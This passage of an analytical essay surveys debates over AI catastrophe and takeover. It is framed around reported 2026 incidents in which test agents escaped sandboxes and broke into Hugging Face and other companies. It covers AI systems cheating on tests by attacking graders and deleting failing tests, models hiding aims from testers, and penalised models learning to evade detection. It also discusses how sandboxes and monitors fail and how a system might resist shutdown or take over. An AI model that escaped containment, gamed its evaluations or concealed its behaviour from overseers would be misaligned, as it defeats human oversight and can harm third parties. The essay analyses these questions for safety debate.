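- control over the relevant physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it had died.

If all four are necessary, defenders need to deny only one. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, and improving pandemic surveillance, all of which would also help against human attackers and natural disasters. He supports AI safety research but opposes halting AI development, because people value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain.

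The Breakthrough Journal writers use RAND's study to argue that extinction is the wrong standard. RAND set nuclear war aside only because the warheads would run out after hundreds of millions or perhaps billions of deaths, but the writers consider such a war unthinkable whether or not anyone survives. They also find RAND's reasoning arbitrary, asking why an AI system that could secretly take over enough industry to overheat the planet could not also build more warheads. They conclude that people should concentrate on plausible catastrophes rather than extinction.

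Others have made the study sound more comforting than it is. The Los Angeles Times columnist writes that Vermeer's team thought extinction threats should probably be ruled out. Vermeer has called predictions of extinction "prophecies" that depend on untestable assumptions. But he also writes in Scientific American that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill everyone, and his team did not rule out two of the three pathways it studied. The team also acknowledged that an attacker could combine methods, for example by aiming nuclear weapons at the survivors of a pandemic. A defence that looks sufficient against each method alone may fail against a combination.

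The most detailed argument is about pathogens. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News that a much more capable system could trick someone into making and releasing a virus, since many people already ask AI models which laboratory experiments to run. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, suggested that it might use an automated laboratory and need no human accomplice. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compared creating a pathogen to building with Lego without instructions. He said that every step depends on the right order, temperature and surroundings, that one misplaced piece ruins the whole, and that if this were easy, designing drugs would be easy too. His comparison is strong evidence that the work is difficult now, but it does not show how long it will stay difficult.

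In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on these dangers, disputes how RAND framed the question. The group argues that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. An AI system that gained control in this way could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed. The group also sees no reason why a superintelligence would keep to three methods that people had thought of. One reader replied that the group should then offer at least one concrete alternative. The point about control is harder to answer, because RAND's numbers measure how difficult it is to kill everyone, and a takeover might require far fewer deaths.

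### Hardening society against a takeover

If the danger is a takeover, people could try to make society hard to take over. RAND researchers have hypothesized that practical safeguards could protect critical infrastructure even against a superintelligence. The safeguards they have in mind are familiar: computers with no network connection, rooms shielded against radio signals, limits on data flow, encryption, and rules that require several people to act together to bypass a control.

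Even critics who expect a superintelligence to be dangerous see a large advantage in hardening infrastructure. A sandbox protects the world only from the models of the developer who uses it, while hardened power grids and water systems would resist any attacker, including a terrorist with a freely available model, a hostile state, or an AI company trying to seize power. Much of the work also overlaps with ordinary security policy. Bloomberg's writers, who think extinction unlikely, still want the government to harden critical infrastructure against AI-enabled hacking.

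Human attackers have already beaten several of the proposed safeguards. The Stuxnet worm, for instance, spread to computers that had no internet connection. Encryption does not help if somebody persuades the person who holds the key to hand it over. Requiring several people to agree makes persuasion less likely to succeed, but only if an argument that works on one of them does not work on the others.

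Defenders would also have a great deal to protect, including weapons, food, water, power stations and the growing number of vehicles that a hacker could turn into weapons. The work would take years, which may be too long if AI improves quickly, and it might not stop a weapon based on undiscovered science. Hardening therefore looks most useful against human attackers and AI systems near today's level, and its value against a superintelligence is speculative.

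### Whether smaller disasters would leave time to react

Korman expects AI to cause harm, but he expects security failures short of extinction to come first and give people many chances to learn. Capuano's account of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, supports him. Capuano told Global Security Mag that defenders learned to fight it "from incident writeups" rather than from tests before release. Capuano therefore wants governments to make companies report security incidents that agents cause, with enough technical detail for others to build defences.

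Korman debated the point with Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, who thinks people worry too little about extinction. Shapira asked him to imagine a billion minds running at ten times human speed and claimed they could take over the world. Korman would bet on humanity, which he thinks could "trivially defeat a country of Einsteins in a data center". Bad things can happen without causing extinction, he said, and "then we get an opportunity to stop things".

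Shapira objected that nobody at the AI companies seems to have a big red button that would stop everything. Korman replied that another company might warn OpenAI, OpenAI might find that it could not stop its own system, and the president could then order a drone strike on it. He added that history is full of situations that could have gone badly but did not.

Shapira's best objection was that people should expect "major qualitative shifts". Humanity's record of recovery is reassuring only if the next danger resembles the earlier ones, and a system much more capable than people might not. Korman accepted that such shifts will come and that one may make life worse. He answered that Shapira still had to show that people could not reverse the damage and would have to keep following the curve "down to the very bottom". This is a fair demand, because showing that a setback would be severe does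 not show that it would be permanent. But Korman assumed that people would notice the trouble in time and still have the means to act. A drone strike, for example, is of little use unless they know where the system is running.

The July incident partly supports him. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by itself, but OpenAI had failed to act on signs that went back to May. As far as is known, the agents made little effort to hide from people, so the episode is weak evidence about a system that tried to hide.

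RAND's findings create a further problem for the argument. In the pathways that the study left open, the attacker must hide the manufacture of gases or pathogens until it is too late. Smaller public disasters might not precede a successful attempt, although failed attempts could provide a warning. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which is sceptical of the extinction argument, proposes looking for checkpoints that any path to extinction would have to pass. People could give the risk more priority whenever one appears, even if no disaster has yet occurred.

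Korman (2026), in *Agent firewalls are the wrong abstraction*, advises companies against products that try to spot dangerous actions while an agent is running. He reasons that if the action itself reveals the danger, permissions and sandboxing could have prevented it. But he does not think sandboxes alone are enough, and another of his posts is titled "3 reasons sandboxing won't secure your AI agent". An agent that reads a company's email needs access to the email, and can misuse that access without leaving its sandbox.

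### The charge of distraction

Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argues that talk of extinction can distort decisions even when the danger is real, because almost any sacrifice looks acceptable when weighed against everyone's death. With 8.3 billion people alive, even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,300 expected deaths, so the conclusion depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows how to measure.

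The article's model of good practice is the Manhattan Project. In 1942 physicists feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that it could not. But they had well-understood equations for the question, and nobody has comparable equations for how a future AI system will behave.

The Breakthrough Journal writers believe the focus on extinction has taken time and attention from the more obvious ways people could misuse AI. The Los Angeles Times columnist says it distracts from job losses and the environmental damage from data centres. Surveys can test these claims about attention even if people still disagree about how dangerous superintelligence would be.

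### What would prove the view wrong

Khlaaf's standard applies to her own side as well. The holders of this view have committed themselves to several expectations that events could contradict:

- Agents will not break out of environments that follow Capuano's rules. A breakout would count against the view if outside auditors had approved the environment beforehand. Without that condition, defenders could always find some flaw afterwards and call the failure ordinary.
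- Agents will go on using the kinds of attack that people already know. The previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's package service does not refute Banks, since human hackers find new flaws all the time. An entirely new class of attack would.
- Dangerous disobedience will stay within experiments. The Breakthrough writers see no clear evidence of it in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, took part in the Hugging Face attack, but with its cyber filters off. A similar attack by an ordinary product, with its safeguards on and no malicious user, would contradict them.
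- Smaller disasters will come before larger ones, and people will respond to them. A sudden catastrophe would refute this, but so would a series of growing disasters after which developers and governments changed little.

*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems estimate the chance that AI will cause disasters of various sizes, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses within a few years, which may help them judge how far to trust the forecasts of larger ones. The systems put the chance that AI will kill about a billion people at below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5% by 2050, so if the chance for AI is just under 5%, AI would account for more than half of the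 total risk.

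## The view that security measures leave the main danger untouched

Other commentators blame the incidents of 2026 mainly on what the agents were trying to do. A better sandbox might have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face, but the agents would still have been looking for a way to cheat. These writers expect more capable systems to search harder and find more ways to cheat, until no barrier that people are willing to use can contain them.

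Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, make the fullest case for this view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter under the name thezvi, applied similar reasoning to the break-ins as they came to light. ControlAI, a campaign group, presses governments to prohibit superintelligence. Mowshowitz is alarmed by existing models, while Yudkowsky and Soares mainly fear future systems that think and plan better than any person. MIRI regards deception by present models as an early, clumsy form of the same problem.

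### The argument applied to barriers

The argument begins with training, which adjusts a model's weights until the model performs well. Nobody can read the model's aims from those weights. Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI systems as "grown, not crafted". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of their book, explains that they compare engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but not how its genes will shape its behaviour. Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, similarly says in the Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026) that developers know what data they put in but have "very little ability to understand and control what AIs are after".

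Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. MIRI illustrates this with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet it left them with a taste for sweet and fatty food, which served them well until they invented junk food. Similarly, an AI system could learn a goal that matches the intended one during training but departs from it in new surroundings. MIRI distinguishes outer alignment, which means choosing a goal that would be safe for a very capable system to pursue, from inner alignment, which means getting any chosen goal into the system at all. It considers inner alignment the more basic problem because developers cannot yet do it reliably even for an imperfect goal.

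Greater ability makes a wrong aim more dangerous. MIRI argues that the persistence an AI needs for long tasks also helps it get past a locked door, a missing password or a supervisor who objects. Engineers therefore have no separate "badness" component to find and remove. As a lower bound on superintelligence, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. In one week they would do nearly 200 years of thinking, although physical experiments would slow them down.

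People build sandboxes and other barriers against the escape routes they can think of, and a more capable system may think of others. In July, OpenAI's agents found another way out soon after the company had rebuilt its package service. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think developers need to plan for the worst case, as computer security experts do, and treat the AI system itself as the possible attacker.

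Repeated attempts also favour the attacker. Suppose each attempt has a chance *s* of getting through, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is then

1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*.

If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts and about a 63% chance in a thousand. Defenders who notice failed attempts can lower the chance that later ones succeed, while agents that share what they learn, as OpenAI's did, can raise it.

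Some barriers do not depend on anyone foreseeing particular attacks. MIRI accepts that people could keep a superintelligence harmless by burying it deep underground with no network connection or human contact. But it would then be useless, and companies build AI because they want it to affect the world. MIRI's claim is therefore the narrower one that developers have no reason to use the barriers that would hold. MIRI says less about arrangements between burial and full access. For example, a system that only wrote mathematical proofs for a computer to check could be valuable with very little human contact.

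The last step in the argument is that operators may not get a chance to fix their mistakes. Security engineers normally learn from a break-in and repair the weakness, but MIRI expects a capable system with the wrong goal to resist both repair and shutdown, since either would make that goal harder to achieve. If the system were also more powerful than its operators, they might never get to apply what they had learned from its first escape. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, whose defects often appear only after launch, when engineers can no longer reach it.

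MIRI (2025) applies this reasoning to an extreme case, in which governments ban all frontier AI development except a single project under tight international controls. It still concludes that by far the most likely outcome is that everyone dies. Few security proposals go further than this, so on this view even the best security would not make it safe to build a superintelligence with current methods.

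### Attempts and successes

The day before OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in, it disclosed that an internal model had kept trying to escape sandboxes and get around restrictions. The same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in mathematics. OpenAI had taken it offline for months, added safeguards, and trained it to retain its instructions better.

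In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, Mowshowitz praised the pause and the disclosure, but he thought OpenAI had left the cause in place because it had not worked out why training produced such behaviour. He wrote that better infrastructure and safeguards "will not be enough" as models improve, and that developers would have to fix the training process, which he said nobody knows how to do.

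Mowshowitz stated his standard most clearly after Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins. *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* argues that a model "fails the test when it tries to escape" or attacks what it should know is a real target, whether or not it succeeds. Success depends partly on how strong the sandbox was that day, while the attempt is evidence about the model, which the developer may later run in many other places.

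Anthropic's case illustrates the point. Because of a miscommunication, the test environment had open internet access 141,006 times. In three of those cases, a model broke into a real company. One model realised what was happening and stopped, while the other two carried on. The barrier to the internet was missing in all three cases, so it cannot explain why only one model stopped. Mowshowitz thinks all three should have recognised that they were in the real world and alerted Anthropic.

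By Mowshowitz's standard, the important number is how often a model attacked a real target, whether or not it broke in. The same figures could also reassure people, because three break-ins in 141,006 is about one in 47,000, but they count only successful attacks.

According to Mowshowitz, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat in 7.8% of its tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. In at least half of its cases, Sol had noticed the rule it was breaking. With two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the most common form of cheating was attacking a system other than the assigned target. The percentages cover cheating of every kind, so they don't measure how often models try to escape, but they support Mowshowitz's claim that the problem extends beyond one model and one company.

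Mowshowitz dismisses the claim that OpenAI simply configured its servers badly, because the agents found a previously unknown flaw. He thinks it reasonable to ask why OpenAI had not cut the test machines off from every network, and answers that doing so would have been inconvenient and very expensive. He still describes total failures of infrastructure and supervision at OpenAI, and faults both companies for leaving models unsupervised without first having them try their best to break out of the sandbox. Capuano, the intrusion-monitoring specialist who considers these ordinary failures, could agree with much of this, but he and Mowshowitz differ over which failure matters most.

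Mowshowitz's standard is difficult to apply because of the phrase "should know". OpenAI's agents clearly meet it, because many of them recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds. AISI's agents are a harder case, because nobody had told them what not to do online. Anthropic's models initially mistook the real companies for part of the exercise. Some would also object that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its safeguards for the test. Mowshowitz replies that the safeguards will not hold in the medium to long term anyway, but the incident cannot confirm that prediction.

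### How the symptoms could disappear

Another worry is that developers could make an AI system look safer without making it safer, through training or through the barriers themselves.

In training, developers can penalise a model whenever they catch it cheating or reasoning about forbidden actions. This may teach the model not to cheat, or only to avoid getting caught. MIRI warns that rejecting systems with dangerous thought patterns can drive those thoughts "underground", so that later tests find fewer warning signs.

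Paul Christiano, who co-invented a widely used method of training models on human ratings and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, lectured on these risks in 2026. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) say in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that penalised models "sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly rather than stop". The word "sometimes" leaves open how often penalties work as intended.

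MIRI also cites "Sleeper Agents", a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to follow secret instructions. The model kept them secret during evaluations and reasoned, though not very competently, about when lying would help it get released. The experiment shows that a model can hide an aim from its testers, but not that ordinary training would produce such an aim, because the researchers planted this one.

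Barriers can also hide problems, because an agent that tries a blocked connection does no damage, and the developer may count the episode as a success for the sandbox and continue with the same training methods. The attempt still appears in the logs, however, and strong barriers with good monitoring could reveal more problems, because researchers can safely watch a model try to get out. The danger is greater when developers punish every attempt they detect and then treat a fall in detected attempts as proof of improvement. Keeping some detection methods out of training would help, since the model would then get no reward for evading them.

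The July transcripts contained little sign of agents hiding from people. In *AI #178*, Mowshowitz accepts that current models do not try very hard to hide what they are doing, but says "that will change". If he is right, a period with few incidents would be hard to interpret, because either better training or better concealment could explain it.

### Whether the case assumes a sudden jump

Kraus objects that Yudkowsky and Soares expect a clean break between systems weak enough to study safely and the first one that could defeat humanity. If abilities grow gradually, developers could use each generation to make the next one safer, and methods that worked on one system might need only small changes for its successor.

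Kraus finds a related weakness in the book's three-chapter story, in which an AI system called Sable evades its safeguards, secretly copies its weights, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Its developer does almost no safety testing, and nobody suspects an AI system even after years of plague. Kraus thinks these assumptions are unrealistic today and will be more so once systems reach Sable's level. He also points out that tighter security at AI companies might stop Sable from copying its weights, and tighter security at laboratories might stop the pandemic, though the book treats such measures as inadequate.

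Readers raised the same issue in the comments on MIRI's essay, which claims that once AI can do a task at all, it vastly outperforms people almost immediately. One critic said this had not happened in chess, mathematics or programming, and a defender of the essay conceded that the sentence was exaggerated. The critic thought that about three years with AI systems near human level would make a takeover roughly three times less likely, partly because people could use those systems to defend themselves.

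Another defender denied that the argument depends on a sudden jump in capability. He asked readers to imagine a city raising a dragon. Its keepers can learn a great deal while it is small, but whether it grows up in ten years or a single day, once it is strong enough to defeat the army they have to rely on what they learned when it was weaker. MIRI calls this the "first critical try". Gradual progress gives people longer to prepare, but they still have to get it right without having practiced under the same conditions.

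A critic replied that a change of conditions does not by itself make failure likely, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia too. The critic said MIRI must therefore explain which differences between weak and powerful systems would cause the old methods to fail, and named one that would. An AI system that is working against the people who run it may behave well until it has a real chance to take over, so its good behaviour before then is weak evidence of how it will behave later. If the system is not working against them, the critic saw much less reason to expect earlier lessons to fail.

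The defender answered with an invented example in which two dozen things change between the safe period and the dangerous one. Researchers notice early forms of twelve and correctly imagine six more in advance. Six changes remain unexpected, and one may be enough to be fatal. He also pointed out that current methods already fail, citing a Claude model that deleted failing software tests instead of fixing the code. The invented numbers illustrate his reasoning, but they are not evidence of how many surprises to expect or how many would be fatal.

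The argument can therefore hold even if progress is slow, but MIRI's near-certainty is harder to defend. Christiano similarly agrees that people get only one chance to align the first system capable of a takeover, but he thinks they can learn something useful from earlier failures. If people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, he puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50%. Slow progress would also make security measures more useful, because people could use them for years to contain systems that they can still correct.

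Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would use the time well, and say in the book's online supplement that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus thinks a claim that broad would need a book of its own. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, September 2026) reviews the summer's events, using the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of several secret AI "civilizations" at OpenAI that started, were wiped out and started again. The restarts support Yudkowsky and Soares's doubts. But OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their work afterwards, which is more than the fictional developer of Sable ever does.

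### Whether "misalignment" is too loose a notion

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose own work critics say endangers the world, complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument for them to answer, and they treat the Yudkowsky and Soares book as the closest thing to one. The Breakthrough Journal writers call the word "misalignment" incoherent. The word raises a similar problem because it covers both a model that cheats on a test and a future system with a lasting goal that conflicts with human survival. An engineer told to fix misalignment may not know what to change or when the job is finished.

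Mowshowitz uses the term fairly concretely, to mean that the models complete tasks in ways they know the user did not intend, including ways the user had tried to block. He says one cause is training that rewards such behaviour. Anyone can count the violations, as AISI did, and compare models. MIRI's distinction between outer and inner alignment adds some precision, because it separates choosing a bad goal from failing to instil the chosen one.

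These replies do not remove the difficulty, because the two accounts describe different things. Mowshowitz describes agents that pursue an assigned task too literally and too hard, while MIRI's argument depends on a system that pursues its own goal over a long period and seeks power to achieve it. The July incident is good evidence that training can produce the first, but much weaker evidence that it can produce the second, since the agents were trying to get a passing score. Christiano thinks the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, but says the agents did not see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take full control.

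The notion is also more useful for detecting a problem than for fixing it. A developer can set a limit on how often a model may break explicit rules and stop work when the model exceeds it. But neither MIRI nor Mowshowitz claims to know a training method that would remove the cause. They see this as a reason to stop, because they think a company that does not know how to fix its system should not make it more powerful.

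### What these writers recommend

None of these writers opposes sandboxes, monitoring or protection against theft. Mowshowitz calls control and supervision "good parts of a defense-in-depth strategy" and says developers should use them. He objects to OpenAI presenting the July break-in as largely an infrastructure problem, because the public might then think a stronger sandbox had solved it.

After fixing a flaw and testing the fix, a security team would normally resume work. Mowshowitz would instead have developers start the training again with a new approach if necessary, and go no further until they know how to prevent the behaviour. His test of OpenAI's seriousness was whether it would scrap the model involved. OpenAI has since permanently deactivated that model, which meets his test, but the next one could behave the same way if the training has not changed enough.

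MIRI wants governments to act because one careful company cannot stop a careless competitor. Its first priority is an "off switch" for frontier AI development. Governments would identify the developers, track the hardware they need, and confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored and secured sites. They would also agree in advance on who could order a shutdown and how staff would carry it out. Much of this is security work, meant to stop development as well as protect it. MIRI hopes that people who reject its forecast will support the off switch anyway, since it would help with smaller accidents, such as AI systems that slow down the internet by getting stuck in loops with one another.

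An off switch helps only if governments use it in time, so MIRI also calls for an effective worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, at least until scientists agree that they can build it without destroying humanity. MIRI thinks the necessary research could take several generations. Rules adopted only by the United States and a few allies would not be enough, so Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty under which governments would monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips.

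Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* appeared in June 2026, just after the US government set up voluntary pre-release reviews of AI models and before the summer's break-ins became public. It argues that such reviews and export controls "fall far short" because they treat AI as a dangerous weapon in human hands, while a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives. Like ControlAI, it calls for an international ban.

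Christiano takes a less absolute view, that developers should probably slow down now until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later, when it matters most. Kraus also sees value in measures short of a ban, especially if alignment proves easier than Yudkowsky and Soares believe. MIRI calls its proposal "a large ask", since it would require rival governments to give up a technology in which each hopes to lead.

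## The view that the same measures serve both concerns

People who disagree strongly about the risk of extinction from AI often support similar security measures. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. Paul Christiano thinks there is a high risk that AI systems will take control of the world within three years. All three want AI companies to improve their security and meet common standards, but they disagree about how much companies must do and what the consequences of a failure would be.

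### A security problem that is still open

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call AI a "normal technology", like electricity and the internet, and consider the usual notion of superintelligence incoherent. They expect companies to adopt new AI methods slowly, because organisations have to change before they can benefit. Electricity did little for factory productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their factories around production lines. If AI spreads at a similar pace, people will have time to make institutions more resilient, which is Kapoor and Narayanan's main answer to catastrophic risk. They oppose drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence and think such measures would do great harm if AI turns out to be normal.

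In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan applied this position to the summer's break-ins in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They agree with security practitioners that the incidents were primarily a security matter. In their view, safety researchers treat any rogue agent as catastrophic because they assume it could cause an endless list of harms. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather identify particular harms and defend against each one. They put cyberattacks first because agents can carry them out without human help, but they also want defences against biological attacks and the risks of military AI.

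They disagree with practitioners who think the industry needs only to apply its old methods. Known techniques would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, they say, but will not keep working as agents improve unless people invest in three areas:

- research into better ways to control increasingly capable agents;
- work to turn existing research and known techniques into tools that companies can use;
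- changes inside companies to make sure that staff adopt the tools.

In the July incident, OpenAI's staff traced a genuine alarm and let the test run continue, which shows why tools alone are not enough. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want standards for how AI companies govern themselves, and laws that make clear when a company must pay for what its agents do. They also think controlling AI should become an occupation, as cybersecurity did.

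Kapoor and Narayanan would spend additional money on containment before alignment. They credit alignment with much of AI's commercial success, but argue that it has received far more attention and investment than containment, so companies have left useful containment techniques unused. Another reason is in the title of an earlier essay by Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar, *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*. A malicious user can look for ways around a model's training or choose a different model. Containment has the same limit, because a criminal who runs his own agent will not sandbox it. Against such criminals, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on defending the likely targets.

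Joshua Saxe, formerly the technical lead for AI security at Meta, told ChinaTalk that better sandboxing and human monitoring would have stopped the summer's incidents, but that today's methods will not be adequate in a year. Developers improve models by running thousands of copies in parallel on longer and more realistic tasks. Realistic tasks require realistic access, such as the ability to download software packages, which OpenAI's agents used in part to escape. More spending on containment may therefore only keep pace with the growing difficulty of containing models.

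### The continuity hypothesis and its authors' mistakes

Kapoor and Narayanan's continuity hypothesis is that dangerous behaviour will become visible, and attract public attention, while AI systems are still too weak to do serious harm. They think the summer's events support it, because the agents were bad at hiding their tracks, the damage was small, and the public reaction was fierce. They credit safety campaigners with keeping companies under pressure. It is still unclear whether companies will change their conduct, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept the answer as a test of their framework.

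The hypothesis is hard to confirm from a list of known incidents. Investigators find clumsy agents more easily than careful ones, so the known cases would look clumsy even if some agents had hidden successfully. The July case also shows how late warning signs can become public. The first signs appeared in May, but the public learned of them only after agents had broken into another company. A stronger test would be to plant known misbehaviour in a company's systems and measure how much of it the monitors catch.

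Kapoor and Narayanan now say they paid too little attention to AI development and evaluation. They wrote in their 2025 essay that the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from its deployment, but the July break-in happened during testing. They also acknowledge that they relied on barriers that slow the adoption of risky products, such as the approval American regulators require for medical devices, and that none of these barriers applied to an experimental model inside a laboratory.

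They were also too confident that companies would take basic precautions. And they underplayed "jaggedness", AI systems' tendency to be very good at some tasks and poor at others, so they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking while remaining weak elsewhere. These corrections weaken their original case more than they acknowledge. If one dangerous ability can advance quickly inside a laboratory, the slow spread of AI through the economy protects people less than the 2025 essay suggested. Their case for containment still holds, and the corrections make it more urgent.

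### Christiano's case for security before brakes

Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series on AI safety, in Toronto in November 2026. He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as someone trying to stop the US military. He said in the lectures, which Wiblin published, that no quantitative model exists for such an event and that any number is a subjective opinion.

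His estimates depend on the period and on what people do. The roughly 50% figure applies to the fastest possible development. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) also reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. By November he thought the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. One reason was a surge of AI results in mathematics during October, which made him think AI research might speed up in the same way. Such a large change in two months shows how sensitive these judgements are to recent news.

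The security practitioner Capuano compared the break-in with misconfigured accounts, while Christiano compares it with an attempted takeover. In Christiano's account, training produces models that pursue high scores, even in new situations. When the tasks were too hard, OpenAI's agents targeted the system that graded them and ended up controlling the computers that ran their evaluation. They were two steps short of a real takeover attempt because they did not treat people as obstacles or aim for full control.

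An agent pursuing a good score needs to control the scorer, but has no obvious reason to take over a government. It would need more power only if people were likely to find out and reverse the result. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Mowshowitz describes how that could happen: a far more capable system might compromise its whole company to protect a faked score, then keep expanding to protect what it had gained. He also describes milder outcomes, in which the system stops once it has its reward, judges the plan too risky, or is caught in time. He suspects that many readers don't believe such an incident could grow out of control, and he is probably right that this is where they disagree with Christiano.

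Christiano says the harm so far has been very small. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he worries that the same behaviour in much more powerful systems trained on a wider range of tasks could cause irreversible harm.

Mowshowitz wants stronger security partly because the threat of theft makes it harder for a company to stop development. Suppose a company finds that its newest model is dangerous and decides not to release it. Foreign spies still have strong reason to steal it. If they succeed, the company loses its lead, and somebody who may be less careful has the model. The company's managers might foresee this and keep working. Mowshowitz thinks people worry too much that rivals will catch up by their own efforts during a pause, and that theft is the more serious danger.

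The company must also notice the danger and be able to act on it. Christiano doubts that present methods of risk assessment and governance are good enough for either. He complains that the most important evidence is private. For example, three METR researchers spent weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on the pace of progress but could not publish the results.

Governments might find it hard to intervene later. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports Christiano's warning that a capable system could recruit human allies and exploit their quarrels. During a shutdown, ordinary people might not know whether an AI system, a company or their own government was to blame. Rules agreed beforehand would help because officials would not need to settle that question during a crisis.

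### Suleyman's ordering

Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, puts containment first for a different reason. "You can't steer something you can't control," he wrote on X in January 2026, in a post reported in NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026). He says that alignment without enforceable limits amounts to "asking nicely". By alignment he means that a system should reflect human values and act in humanity's interests, not just that it obeys its developers.

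Suleyman's ordering makes sense for an experiment. A developer who does not yet know what a new model will do should test it where mistakes cannot spread, and only then give it more freedom. The ordering is less convincing as a general rule, because if MIRI is right about barriers, a developer would need to align a superintelligence before switching it on. Suleyman's plans partly avoid this problem. He calls an AI system that sets its own objectives and improves itself "the anti-goal", and wants Microsoft to build systems for particular fields instead.

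Suleyman's example is a medical system that solved 85% of difficult published diagnostic cases, while human doctors solved roughly 20%. This suggests that a specialised system can be very useful, but it does not measure how well anyone could contain a more general one. Suleyman also has a commercial interest in the argument, since it favours the products Microsoft is developing over those of its rivals.

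Kapoor and Narayanan also want more containment, but their reason is that companies have neglected it, so their preference could change once companies caught up. Suleyman thinks alignment depends on containment, so he would put containment first even then.

### One measure, three aims: protecting model weights

Protecting model weights serves different purposes for different groups. A company wants to stop competitors and criminals from taking a product it spent heavily to develop. A government wants to keep a rival state from acquiring a tool for hacking or weapons research. People concerned about existential risk want to keep a dangerous system from reaching someone who will run it without safeguards, and to let its developer stop work without losing control of the system. All three would support limiting staff access, having outsiders test the defenses by attacking them, and keeping only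 a small number of closely guarded copies.

The two concerns would not support the same amount of protection. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) describes five security levels, based on the attackers a developer could expect to stop. The last column of the table is an interpretation, since RAND's levels rank attackers without specifying an aim.

| Level | Attackers the developer should usually stop | Approximate scale of the attack | Aim it would satisfy |
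|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | None of the three |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A minimum for selling a product |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million | Most commercial needs |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million | National security, for models of moderate military value |
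| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | National security and existential risk, for the most dangerous models |

A company has good financial reasons to stop well below the top. It gains from an improvement if

Δ*p* × *L* > *c*,

where Δ*p* is the reduction in the chance of theft, *L* is the company's loss from a theft and *c* is the cost of the improvement. Suppose an improvement costs $500 million and lowers the chance of theft by ten percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $2 billion, the improvement saves it $200 million on average, so it loses money by paying. If the same theft would cost the whole country $20 billion, the country gains $2 billion on average. A government could then reasonably require the improvement or help to pay for it. Someone who includes a chance of extinction in *L*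 could justify almost any expense, and this is the kind of reasoning that critics of extinction talk distrust.

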